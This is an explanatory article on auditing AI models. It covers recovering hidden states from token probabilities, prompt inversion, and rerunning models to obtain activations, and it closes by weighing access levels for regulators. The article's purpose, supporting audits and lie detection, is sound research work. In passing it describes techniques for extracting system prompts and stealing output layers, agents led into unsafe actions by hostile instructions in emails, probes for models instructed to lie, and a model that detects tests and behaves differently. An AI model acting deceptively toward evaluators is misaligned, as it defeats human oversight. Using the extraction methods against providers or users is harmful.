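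Both approaches also depend on a detector, which may respond to texture alone. Some of the pictures from SAE-Audit showed cat fur without a cat. The detector initially recognised the painter Georges Seurat's style in 94 per cent of the pictures from one ESD model. When Shi and colleagues added "a pointillist painting" to the labels it could choose from, the figure fell to 19 per cent. For the original model's Seurat pictures, it fell only from 88 to 75 per cent, so the intervention had mostly restored the dots of paint.

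A failed recovery is also inconclusive. SAE-Audit restored Van Gogh's style in at most 15 per cent of cases for any method tested. But his brushwork returned when Shi and colleagues added the average difference in activations without selecting any features.

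## Recovering a language model's last hidden state from its token probabilities

An auditor with enough token probabilities can find a language model's last hidden state by solving linear equations, although one ambiguity usually remains. This avoids the search needed to find an image generator's latent code.

### The final step of a language model

The last layer's hidden state, h, is a vector of D numbers. The output matrix W has one row of D numbers for each of the V tokens in the vocabulary. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in its row by the matching number in h and adds up the products. The result is the token's logit, so the full list of logits is Wh. The softmax function then turns the logits ℓ into probabilities:

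pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ) / S, where S = exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_V).

The hidden state's dimension D is usually much smaller than the vocabulary size V. In LLaMA 7B, for example, a hidden state of 4,096 numbers determines the probabilities of 32,000 tokens.

Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, use this redundancy to recover hidden prompts. Their first theorem is that log-ratios of token probabilities are a linear function of h. They prove it using the geometry of probability distributions, but ordinary algebra is enough:

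1. Take the logarithm of the softmax formula: log pᵢ = ℓᵢ − log S.
2. S is the same for every token, so subtracting the logprob of a reference token, such as the last one in the vocabulary, removes it: log pᵢ − log p_V = ℓᵢ − ℓ_V.
3. Each logit is a row of W times h, so log(pᵢ/p_V) = (wᵢ − w_V)·h.

The rows of W don't change from one output to the next, so each log-ratio is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, with fixed weights. D log-ratios, which require D + 1 logprobs, give D equations for the D unknowns in h. These equations can be written as r = Ah, where r is the list of log-ratios and each row of A is a difference wᵢ − w_V. An auditor who knows W can solve for h if no equation follows from the others. An auditor who doesn't know W still has r, which is h transformed by an unknown linear map.

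The theorem doesn't guarantee that the equations are independent. Nazir and colleagues got better results with D + 100 tokens chosen at random than with the first D in the vocabulary, probably because some of the first D have rows that are nearly linearly dependent.

### An example with three tokens

Suppose the hidden state is h = (2, 1) and the vocabulary has three tokens.

| Token | Row of W | Logit | Probability | Logprob | Log-ratio against the third token |
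|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.245 | −1.408 | −1 |
| Second | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.090 | −2.408 | −2 |
| Third | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.665 | −0.408 | 0 |

The first row minus the third is (0, −1), so the first log-ratio gives −h₂ = −1. The second row minus the third is (−1, 0), so the second log-ratio gives −h₁ = −2. The auditor recovers h = (2, 1) exactly, but must know W to do so.

### The unknown linear map

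Without W, many hidden states fit the same probabilities. Let M be any matrix that has an inverse. If Mh replaces h and WM⁻¹ replaces W, the logits are

(WM⁻¹)(Mh) = Wh,

so every probability stays the same. In the example, suppose M turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₁ + h₂, 2h₂). The hidden state becomes (3, 2), and the rows of the new output matrix are (1, −0.5), (0, 0.5) and (1, 0). The logits are still 2, 1 and 3.

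In a real model, the earlier layers would have to produce Mh instead of h, which they can't do for every M. Most language models normalise the hidden state to a fixed length just before the last step, and a rotation preserves that length, while an arbitrary M would not. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) proves that the other layers of a transformer, the standard design for language models, can be adjusted to produce a suitably rotated hidden state without changing the output. Outputs alone can therefore never determine W exactly.

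In principle, an auditor could narrow the unknown map to a rotation. Normalisation puts the hidden states on a sphere, and W stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, so the auditor could use the ellipsoid's shape to work out how W stretches each direction. Khilar (2026) did this almost perfectly for a toy model with D = 64 in *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*. In *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) calculate that a model with D = 4,096 would require about 8.4 million complete outputs. Computing time grows as the sixth power of D, and they estimate that the computation for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors. They warn against taking this extrapolation too literally, but for now an auditor of a large model should assume that the map could be any invertible matrix.

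### What an auditor can do without knowing the map

The dimension D survives, because an invertible map doesn't change the number of independent directions in a set of vectors.

Linear probes also work on the recovered vector r = Ah. A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, with weights u, and checks whether it exceeds a threshold. Applying the weights (A⁻¹)ᵀu to r gives the same sum. In the example, a probe that computes h₁ − h₂ = 1 from the hidden state could compute r₁ − r₂ = −1 − (−2) = 1 from the recovered vector. The auditor doesn't need to work out these weights, because training a probe on labelled outputs, such as known lies and honest replies, finds suitable ones. The probe must receive log-ratios for the same tokens in the same order every time. With few labelled examples, it may do worse than a probe on the true hidden states, because the usual training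 penalties favour small weights and the unknown matrix A changes which weights are small.

Comparisons within one model are also possible, but only some of them. Equal hidden states remain equal, and a state halfway between two others remains halfway. Angles and distances can change. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles, but the map M above turns them into (1, 0) and (1, 2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.45. A high similarity between two recovered states therefore doesn't show that the original states were similar. (If the remaining uncertainty were only a rotation, angles and distances would be reliable.)

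An auditor can't use a direction identified in another model without knowing how the two models' coordinates relate. Suppose researchers find that an open model's hidden state moves along a particular vector when it refuses a request. That vector is in the open model's coordinates, and the auditor doesn't know how those relate to the recovered ones. The exception is when a company serves an open model with its published W, because the auditor can then solve for the true h. Nazir and colleagues tried to align different models using the tokens they share, but a prompt-recovery network trained on one model lost more than half its score on a model from another family.

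Hidden states recovered at different times are comparable only if the provider has kept the same W. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, propose a check based on the fact that all of a model's possible logit vectors lie in a D-dimensional space determined by W. They tested one output of Pythia-70m, a small open model, against versions saved at different points in training, and it lay only in the space of the version that produced it. An auditor could interpret an update by comparing both the space and the logits for fixed prompts before and after it.

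| Logits for fixed prompts | Space of possible logits | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | No update |
| Different | Same | A new hidden prompt, or training that left W alone |
| Different | Changed in only a few directions | LoRA, which adds a small trained correction to the weights |
| Different | Different | Full fine-tuning |

The second row is the useful one for an auditor, because probes trained before the update still refer to the same coordinates. A provider could change the coordinates without changing the space by multiplying W by an invertible matrix, but ordinary training is unlikely to do that. The third row is more speculative, since Finlayson and colleagues had no efficient way to detect such changes.

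### What researchers learned about production models in 2024

Two groups applied this mathematics to commercial models at about the same time. Carlini and colleagues tested five of OpenAI's models with the company's permission, and OpenAI confirmed every hidden dimension they found.

| Model | Hidden dimension | Source and status |
|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | Carlini and colleagues, confirmed |
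| babbage | 2,048 | Carlini and colleagues, confirmed |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | Carlini and colleagues, confirmed |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, two versions | Withheld at OpenAI's request | Carlini and colleagues, confirmed |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, a third version | 4,600 to 4,650 measured, 4,096 guessed | Finlayson and colleagues, unconfirmed |

For ada and babbage, Carlini and colleagues also recovered the whole output matrix, up to the unknown map, for less than $20. After the best possible alignment, the typical error per entry was below 0.0007. They could also tell which kind of normalisation the two models used, and they later deleted the data.

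Finlayson and colleagues guessed that the model's hidden dimension is 4,096 because hidden dimensions are usually powers of two. They suggest that faulty outputs inflated the raw figure, which would take about 500 of them. This is possible, but babbage-002's hidden dimension of 1,536 shows that OpenAI doesn't always choose a power of two. They then inferred that the model probably uses about 7 billion parameters for each token, as most known models of that width do. This inference is weaker still, because it relies on the guess of 4,096 and also assumes that OpenAI chose typical proportions.

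The measured dimension can also differ from the number in the model's design. Carlini and colleagues tested six open models and came within one of the correct dimension for five of them. For GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768 because the other 11 dimensions showed up only in a more precise calculation. A provider could also mislead an auditor on purpose. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding weak random components to its last step.

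### Which services return logprobs in 2026

Both groups relied on the logprobs in the replies and on logit bias, a setting that lets users raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. After Carlini and colleagues privately disclosed their results, OpenAI and Google changed their services to block the method or make it more expensive. Finlayson and colleagues thought removing logit bias would be effective but would also take away a useful way to control generated text. According to Nazir and colleagues, some services had deprecated the setting by 2025 but had not removed it.

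Providers have since reduced access to logprobs too. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists how many top tokens each model returns logprobs for.

| Provider | Models | Maximum number of top tokens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 | 20 |
| OpenAI | o1, GPT-5 | None |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | 5, in some configurations |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20 |
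| Google | Gemini 3.0 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None |
| Anthropic | All Claude models | None |

The newest model in this list dates from March 2026. Developers' forum posts add some details. On Google's forum, *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)* reports that neither model in its title returns logprobs, while the older Gemini 2.5 Flash does. On OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models don't support them. *GPT-5.1/5.2*, on the same forum, reports that both models return logprobs with reasoning switched off, but not when the user also requires the reply to follow a fixed data format. These individual reports suggest what "some configurations" means in practice.

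Other providers still offer logprobs. *LLM-FACETS* (2026) lists DeepSeek and xAI, as well as OpenAI, among those that do. *Ventor-QTest* (2026), which checks whether hosting companies run the model they claim to, received the top 20 logprobs from the official service it used as a reference, apparently DeepSeek's.

Documentation can be misleading about a particular model. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists a documented range of 0 to 20 for OpenAI's current interface and up to 20 for Google's, although Hsiao found lower limits or none on their newer models. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) obtained usable logprobs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, while the other closed services it tried refused the request or returned nothing usable. An auditor should send a test request before planning an audit around logprobs.

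### Short lists and rounding

Even 20 logprobs are far too few to recover a hidden state with D = 4,096, because they give only 19 log-ratios and the auditor needs 4,096. In the three-token example, the log-ratio between the top two tokens gives h₂ = 1 but doesn't depend on h₁. The auditor could work out the third probability in that example because all three add up to 1, but when thousands of probabilities are missing, this gives only their total. The tokens in the list also change from one position to the next, so the auditor doesn't get the same measurements each time.

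A short list of the most probable tokens may be enough for a narrower question. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses the probability that a model answers "yes" when asked to judge a piece of reasoning. Restricting the calculation to the top 20 tokens changed the paper's accuracy measure by less than 0.0001, because the verdict words were nearly always among them. This works only because the auditor knows in advance which tokens matter and the model is likely to give them high probability.

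Recovering the full hidden state h would require the provider to return logprobs for a fixed set of more than D tokens. A provider willing to do this could send h itself, which is slightly less data and avoids the unknown map.

Rounding matters most when tokens have similar rows in W. Suppose the second token's row in the example were (1.01, 0), almost the same as the first token's. The two log-ratios would be −1 and −0.98, and their difference of 0.02 equals 0.01 × h₁, which correctly gives h₁ = 2. If rounding turned −0.98 into −0.97, the auditor would get h₁ = 3, so an error of 0.01 in a log-ratio would cause an error of 1 in h₁. Extra tokens help by adding equations that are less alike. Repeating a request may also reveal some of the noise, since Finlayson and colleagues found in 2024 that OpenAI's service could return slightly different probabilities for the same input.

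The dimension is much less sensitive to such errors. Khilar added random noise to the logits of the toy model and still measured 64 dimensions when the noise was as large as the logits themselves. The error in the recovered W grew in proportion to the noise.

### Why the method stops at the last layer

Each set of logprobs gives only the hidden state from which the model predicted one token. OpenAI once returned logprobs for prompt tokens too, but has removed that option. With reasoning models, the auditor also cannot get the hidden states from the reasoning before the reply, which may be of most interest.

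Earlier layers can't be recovered, for a different reason. In a transformer, each layer adds its own vector to a running total, and the last step computes the logprobs only from the normalised total. Leaving normalisation aside, a total of (2, 1) might be (1, 1) from one layer plus (1, 0) from another, or (5, −3) plus (−3, 4). Both cases give the same logprobs. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method to earlier layers, because those layers are nonlinear.

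Khilar argues that this is a limit on the information in the outputs, which a cleverer algorithm would not overcome. In a toy model with one extra layer, the inputs varied in only 8 of 64 dimensions, so Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 numbers in one of that layer's weight matrices without affecting any output. In another example, which applies directly to activations, Khilar added two units to the layer whose effects on the output cancelled exactly. Both units have activations every time the model runs, but no logprob depends on them. These examples cover only small artificial networks, and Khilar does not prove the result for realistic ones.

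## Recovering the input and rerunning the model to obtain its activations

An auditor who has a model's weights can obtain its inner activations by working out the complete input and rerunning the model on it. This includes the activations of earlier layers, which token probabilities don't determine. The rerun reproduces the original activations only if the input, weights and arithmetic match those of the original run.

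### Rerunning an image generator

For the digit generator described earlier, the correct code and the weights are enough to compute every hidden activation. A code that only produces a very similar picture may give the wrong activations. For example, a one-unit error in some direction of the code could change the first hidden layer by 2 but the picture by only 0.05, so the picture would look right even though the activations in that layer were wrong.

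Rerunning a diffusion model also requires the original settings, including the prompt, and any noise that a random sampler added. With 50 steps and guidance that runs the network twice per step, there are 100 sets of activations. An error in the starting noise affects these activations from the first step.

### What a language model rerun requires

A language model's hidden state at any position depends on the weights and on the tokens up to and including that position. To rerun an old conversation, the auditor needs:

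1. the exact weights, since a later version of the model computes different activations from the same text
2. every token of the input, including the operator's hidden instructions, earlier messages, and any documents or search results that the software inserted
3. the tokens that the model sampled, including any reasoning that the provider hides from users
4. the numerical precision of the original run.

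The auditor gives the model the recorded reply as input instead of having it generate a new one. The auditor therefore doesn't need the random numbers used to sample the original reply, and the model can process all the tokens in one pass.

Even when all of this matches, the activations may differ slightly. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. With three significant digits, adding 1,000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1,000, while adding the two 4s first gives 1,010. According to *DiFR* (2025), the order can depend on the software routine, how the provider groups requests into batches, and the hardware.

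In *TOPLOC*, Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025) measured these differences to check whether companies run the model they advertise. They recorded the 128 largest values in the last layer's hidden state while a model generated text. They then reran the same tokens and counted how many of the largest values did not match in position or approximate size. In some tests, the original run included a hidden instruction, such as one to praise tacos in every reply, and the rerun left it out.

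| Difference between the original run and the rerun | Values that failed to match, out of 128 |
|---|---|
| Graphics processors only | At most 20 |
| Software for the attention layers only | At most 28 |
| Instruction to praise tacos missing | At least 67 |
| Instruction to avoid the subject of poverty missing | At least 74 |
| Instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement missing | At least 95 |
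| Different model | At least 125 |

Leaving out instructions as short as four tokens changed the last layer's activations far more than changing the hardware did.

Large activations are the easiest to reproduce. At the 2,048th token that Llama 3.1 8B generated, 99.5 per cent of the 128 largest values kept the same approximate size in the rerun, compared with 91.5 per cent of all 4,096 values. A probe that relies heavily on small activations could therefore give a noisier score.

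Numerical precision also matters. When the original run used 16-bit numbers and the rerun used 32-bit ones, every comparison failed Ong and colleagues' test. In the closest cases the values differed by well under 1 per cent, which would probably not change a probe's classification. Some providers round much more coarsely to save memory. *DiFR* can detect 4-bit rounding almost perfectly from the hidden states for two output tokens, so an auditor should ask what precision the provider used.

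Storing complete hidden states takes a lot of space. Ong and colleagues calculate that the last layer alone would take 6.7 terabytes for 100,000 conversations of 4,096 tokens with Llama 3.1 70B. Their compressed record takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. If a company kept such records, an auditor could later check whether a rerun had used the right input. However, the records cover only the last layer, and Ong and colleagues warn that small changes to a prompt are much harder to detect.

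### Recovering the prompt from the outputs

If nobody logged the input, the auditor has to infer it. Nazir and colleagues trained a network called PILS to do this from the target model's logprobs. They ran the model on about 2 million known prompts and recorded its token probabilities at several consecutive output steps. They then reduced each set of probabilities to a short vector of log-ratios, which carries the same information as the last hidden state, and trained PILS to reconstruct the prompt from the sequence of vectors.

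The table shows how often each method recovered every token of the prompt. The familiar prompts are new examples from the collection that PILS trained on. The helpful-harmless prompts come from conversations that Anthropic collected to train assistants.

| Target model and prompts | Best earlier logprob method | Text-only method | PILS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat, familiar | 23.4% | 21.1% | 51.1% |
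| Llama 2 Chat, coding | 8.2% | 16.9% | 60.5% |
| Llama 2 Chat, helpful-harmless | 6.6% | 1.2% | 13.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, familiar | Not tested | Not tested | 32.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, coding | Not tested | Not tested | 21.6% |
| Llama 3 Instruct, helpful-harmless | Not tested | Not tested | 5.1% |

Longer outputs help because a model often repeats or paraphrases parts of its prompt as it goes on. For familiar prompts to Llama 2 Chat, exact matches rose from 24 per cent with one output token to 51 per cent with 64. The Llama 3 tests used only 32 tokens, and with the same settings PILS recovered 45 per cent of the familiar prompts from Llama 2 Chat. The shorter outputs therefore explain a little of the difference between the two models. Nazir and colleagues suspect that Llama 3's more thorough safety training accounts for the rest.

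Asking a model to repeat its prompt is sometimes enough to recover it. The best of several such requests recovered 64.5 per cent of the helpful-harmless prompts from the base version of Llama 2, which has no chat training, compared with 35 per cent for PILS. Asking recovered none from Llama 2 Chat.

Most auditors have only the reply text or a few logprobs. *PTP* (2026) notes that the earlier logprob method needs the full set of probabilities, while the text-only method works from ordinary replies. According to *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (2025), an attacker trying to recover a user's prompt may see only one output, whereas an attacker trying to recover the system prompt (the operator's instructions) can keep sending queries and collect many outputs. An auditor can do the same for a system prompt as long as the service still uses it.

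Nazir and colleagues nevertheless found system prompts much harder to recover. They report no exact-match rates for these prompts, only measures of overlap such as token F1, a score from 0 to 100 for how many tokens two texts share. PILS scored 38 and 34 on two collections of system prompts, compared with 89 for familiar user prompts. Further training on 50 examples from each collection raised the scores to 51 and 44.

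### How much a few wrong tokens matter

A recovered prompt with a high token F1 can still contain a serious mistake. The score combines the share of recovered tokens that are in the true prompt with the share of true tokens that the method recovered. Suppose the invented financial assistant's instructions were "Do not recommend this fund" and an auditor recovered "Do recommend this fund". If each word is one token, all four recovered tokens are correct and only one of the five true tokens is missing, so the F1 is 89. PILS also averaged 89 on familiar prompts to Llama 2 Chat.

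The activations before the first wrong token in the recovered input are still correct, but all activations from that token onwards depend on the mistake. An error in the prompt can therefore affect the activations for the whole reply.

In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) measured the error in the recovered states in the last layer of GPT-2 small, using texts of ten tokens. When every token was correct, the total squared error was about 10⁻¹¹, which is only rounding, and it was about ten orders of magnitude larger when at least one token was wrong. The ratio is so large because the error for a correct text is almost zero. The result shows that an auditor who has the original states can easily detect a mistake, but not that the mistake would change the result of a probe.

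von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, estimated how far the last token's state moves for each token that differs between two prompts, concentrating on the pairs that the model separates least. The movement became smaller as prompts got longer. Some mistakes in a long prompt may thus have little effect on the last state, but the least sensitive pairs can't tell an auditor what a typical mistake would do.

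None of these studies measured how errors in prompt recovery affect a probe. An auditor could measure this on conversations whose full input they know by recovering each prompt from the output alone, running the model once with the true prompt and once with the recovered one, and comparing the activations and probe scores. For a real incident, an auditor who has some logprobs from the original reply can at least check whether the recovered prompt reproduces them.

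### Why different prompts give different hidden states

Two 2025 papers strengthened the link between hidden states and text. The main result, proved in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), is that two different prompts almost never give the same hidden state at the last token. A function is injective if it always turns different inputs into different outputs.

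The proof covers transformers that read from left to right and have a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length. Every component must be real-analytic, which is a strong form of smoothness that polynomials and exponentials have. Training must begin from random weights drawn from a continuous distribution and take a finite number of gradient descent steps, with step sizes between 0 and 1. The argument then runs as follows:

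1. Take two different prompts and treat the squared distance between their last states as a function of the weights.
2. Because this function is real-analytic, it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set with no volume.
3. Rule out the first possibility by constructing weights that separate the prompts. For example, the last position can attend almost entirely to the first token where they differ.
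4. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the sets for all pairs together still have no volume. Random starting weights have zero probability of falling in them.
5. A gradient step can stretch or bend the space of weights, but it almost never flattens a region. Training therefore has zero probability of moving the weights into one of these sets.

Suppose a toy model has two weights, u and v, and turns token number x into the state ux + vx². Tokens 1 and 2 give the states u + v and 2u + 4v, which are equal only if u + 3v = 0. This equation describes a line in the plane of possible weights, and a random point in the plane has zero probability of lying on it.

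The theorem doesn't guarantee that two states are far enough apart to distinguish in practice. Computers also store numbers with limited precision, so the argument about training no longer strictly applies, as von Strauss notes. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore searched for identical states among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, and found none. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 in the first layer and 0.62 in the last.

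The theorem shows that hidden states determine the prompt. This does not mean that an auditor can recover the hidden states from a reply, because many prompts can lead to the same reply. For example, "What is the capital of France?" and "Name the capital of France" may both produce "Paris", although their hidden states differ. The theorem also implies that an auditor who reruns the model on an approximate prompt will almost never get exactly the right states.

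*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how to extend the proof from hidden states to the model's full output probabilities, with the same caveat about limited precision. Even if the extension holds, a reply contains only the tokens sampled from those probabilities.

### Recovering text from hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues turn the theorem into an algorithm, SipIt, which recovers a text exactly from the model's weights and the hidden states at one layer. It recovers the tokens from left to right, trying candidates at each position until one reproduces the observed state. The table shows this for a vocabulary of a, b and c and the hidden text "a b". The states are invented, and each is a single number for simplicity.

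| Position | Text so far | State with a | State with b | State with c | Observed state | Recovered token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.4 | 0.3 | a |
| 2 | a | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | b |

SipIt tries each vocabulary token at most once at each position. For 20 tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257, this means at most about a million trials, compared with about 10⁹⁴ possible texts. SipIt uses gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It recovered all 100 test prompts of this length from GPT-2 small, in an average of 28 seconds each.

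SipIt needs the states at every position. Nikolaou and colleagues claim only that the last token's state identifies the prompt in principle, and they leave an efficient method for recovering the prompt from that state to future work. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) nevertheless describes SipIt as working from the last token's state alone. Logprobs for a reply aren't enough either, because they give no states for the earlier tokens of the prompt. SipIt would be most useful if a provider had saved the states from a single layer. An auditor could recover the text from them, then rerun the model to obtain the states at all the other layers.

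Słowikowski and Majewski tried a slower search that resembles the search for a latent code. At each position, gradient descent adjusts a continuous vector in place of the unknown token until the model's output state is close to the observed one. The method then tests the nearest real tokens. It recovered 66.9 per cent of ten-token prompts exactly with 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidate tokens, and 97.5 per cent with 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates. They attribute the improvement to the extra candidates, but their tests suggest that doubling the steps alone raises the figure to about 84 per cent. On a shared set of 100 prompts, SipIt recovered them all and was at least 27 times as fast.

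The slower method has one advantage for an auditor, who can find where a recovery has failed without the original text by checking the remaining error at each position. Most failures involved common words and punctuation, such as "the", "and" and the comma, whose vectors lie close to those of other tokens. The method rarely got names, digits or technical terms wrong.

Rounding can prevent recovery if it makes two states identical, and the effect depends on whether the provider rounds the weights or the activations. Nikolaou and colleagues rounded the weights of three models to 4 or 8 bits and found no identical states. SipIt recovered all 50 test prompts from each of two models with 4-bit weights. von Strauss rounded the activations instead and found no identical states at 8 bits but a few at 4 bits, mostly in deeper layers. Rounding the activations directly limits the values the states can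 take, whereas rounding the weights gives a slightly different model whose activations can still take many values.

Rounding can't make two states identical if it moves each by less than half the distance between them. In the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, each state has 4,096 numbers, and the smallest distance found between the states of two test prompts was 0.62. A rounding step below 0.62/√4,096, or about 0.0097, is therefore certain to keep the states of those prompts distinct. Coarser steps may also do so.

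Saved states are as sensitive as the text. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama 3 8B with a token F1 of about 87. They also trained a network to invert states without using the model's weights, and it scored about 82 on prompts of around 1,000 tokens. They give a safety auditor as an example of someone who could read users' messages this way.

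### Signals that come from the reconstructed prompt

A rerun shows how the model responds to the auditor's prompt, which may differ from the original. Suppose the regulator investigating the financial assistant guesses that its hidden instructions told it to favour the fraudulent product, and includes that instruction in the rerun. A probe for deception may then respond to the added instruction. This would look like evidence about the original run, even if the original prompt contained no such instruction.

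Sinha (2026), in *Exposure Is Not Commitment*, ran into a similar problem when using activations to predict whether AI agents would take unsafe actions after reading hostile instructions in emails and web pages. Early results were inflated because the prompts used to capture activations accidentally included the proposed action and details of the attack. Sinha removed this information and labelled each activation as coming from either the exact original text or a prompt rebuilt from records.

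Prompt recovery can cause the same kind of leak. PILS partly relies on words that the reply shares with the prompt, so a recovery network may write the reply's conclusion into the prompt it recovers. A probe that seems to predict the reply may then just be detecting that conclusion.

Sinha also found that one probe, trained to separate unsafe runs from all others, had mainly learned to detect hostile instructions. It perfectly distinguished clean runs from runs in which the agent saw a hostile instruction but acted safely. Among runs with a hostile instruction, however, its scores before the action ranked an unsafe run above a safe one only 67 per cent of the time. A different probe, trained only on runs with hostile instructions, ranked them correctly 85 per cent of the time, but so did a simple classifier that read the visible text.

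An auditor who is unsure what the prompt was should write several versions that could plausibly have led to the same reply, rerun the model on each, and report all the results. If a signal appears only when the prompt contains the suspected instruction, the finding depends on the auditor's guess. Running a text classifier on the same prompts would show whether the activations provide any information beyond the words.

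## What an auditor can recover at each level of access

Suppose a regulator investigating the invented financial assistant described earlier asks to see what the deployed model represented when it recommended the fraudulent fund. The regulator wants to know, for instance, whether the model's activations marked the fund as fraudulent while the reply praised it. The table shows what an auditor could recover at each access level.

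| Access | What the auditor can recover | What the auditor must assume | Check that could expose a wrong assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text or images only | How the model behaves now, and prompts that might have led to the answer | The service still runs the model that gave the answer | Resend prompts whose original replies somebody saved, and compare many replies |
| Logprobs | The last hidden state, up to an unknown linear map, if they cover enough fixed tokens | The output matrix has not changed | Test whether old and new logprobs fit the same space of possible outputs |
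| Hidden states from the developer | The activations at the supplied layers | The states come from the run in question | Test whether they predict that run's logprobs |
| Weights | Every activation for any input the auditor has | The input, model version and precision match the original run | Compare the rerun with any logprobs or activations saved at the time |

With text alone, the auditor can't recover the activations, because different hidden states can produce the same word. One might give "buy" a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6. Asking the assistant why it recommended the fund only yields more text. The auditor can still learn what the recommendation depends on by changing one detail of the conversation at a time and seeing when the recommendation changes. For images, the auditor also can't use gradient search at this level unless the generator's weights can be downloaded.

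An auditor can check developer-supplied hidden states because the log-ratio of two tokens' probabilities is a fixed weighted sum of the numbers in the last hidden state. If the state has 4,096 numbers, the auditor can estimate the weights from somewhat more than 4,096 positions, then predict the log-ratio at a few hundred others. The predictions would fail if the states came from a different run. The check requires the logprobs of both tokens at every position, tests only the last layer, and wouldn't catch a developer who supplied false logprobs to match.

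Even with the right activations, the auditor has only lists of numbers. To connect them with fraud, the auditor needs a probe trained on labelled examples, and having the right activations doesn't guarantee that the probe is reliable.

### What extra access buys

Goyal and colleagues measured how much model access, queries and probe size each contribute to an audit. They trained probes for three tasks at every combination of the three resources, and ran each combination 64 times. They scored the probes for two of the tasks by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen lie (or manipulated response) above a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

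| Task | More access to internals | More queries | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating a fairness gap | Cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | Cuts the error by 0.04 to 0.10, with larger probes | Cuts the error by 0.02 to 0.10 |
| Detecting manipulated responses | Raises AUROC from 0.50 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps, except for the smallest probes |
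| Detecting lies | First hidden layer adds 0.13 AUROC, and each further layer 0.01 or less | Going from 100 to 3,000 adds about 0.17 without hidden layers and 0.06 with them | A probe 25 times as large adds at most 0.035 |

The fairness gap is the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. An auditor can estimate it directly from the predictions, so the main requirement is having enough of them.

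In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer answers a query with the model's response to a different input. Goyal and colleagues chose that input to reverse the prediction while keeping the model's apparent confidence similar. A probe given only the prediction did no better than guessing. Adding the middle hidden layer barely improved AUROC, but then adding the layer nearest the input raised it by 0.05, plausibly because that layer retains information about the input that later layers lose. An auditor who relies on hidden states from the developer should therefore ask for an early layer as well as the last one.

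The lie-detection task is closest to the regulator's request. With 3,000 transcripts and no access to hidden layers, probes reached an AUROC of 0.90. With access to one hidden layer, they reached 0.92 with 100 transcripts and 0.98 with 3,000, so thirty times as many transcripts did not quite make up for the missing layer. The tradeoff between data and access varied by model. With only the reply text, AUROC ranged from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, and for Mistral more data could replace access to hidden layers.

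The study probably understates how useful logprobs could be, because at that level of access the probe received only eight numbers summarising the logprobs of the whole reply. The logprobs of a few thousand fixed tokens would determine the last hidden state, which is close to the hidden layer that gave most of the benefit. Goyal and colleagues did not test a probe with these logprobs, and current services return too few for an auditor to try it.

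A larger problem is that the probes learned from models that had been told to lie. The probes did not see the instruction, but the hidden states may have carried traces of it, as in Sinha's experiments with hostile instructions. On new kinds of lies, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67, even with full access and the most data. In one kind, the model gives one answer in neutral conditions and a different one under pressure. For these lies, probes scored 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral, and adding hidden states made them slightly worse than using logprobs alone. Nobody would have given the financial assistant the kind of instruction to lie used in the training examples, so a regulator could have all its activations and still get a meaningless score from this kind of probe.

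### The case for testing behaviour alone

Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit. Their argument about dormant capabilities, mentioned earlier, supports giving auditors access to weights, or at least to fine-tuning, because an auditor who can only read hidden states cannot retrain the model.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* lists the advantages of black-box access. An auditor can apply the same test to models of any design, repeat it cheaply, and use it to examine a system's past and future behaviour. Black-box access also carries less risk for the developer than stronger forms of access. According to the paper, the results are also guaranteed to reflect how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee fails if the provider gives auditors a different model from the one customers use, or if the model detects a test and behaves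 differently.

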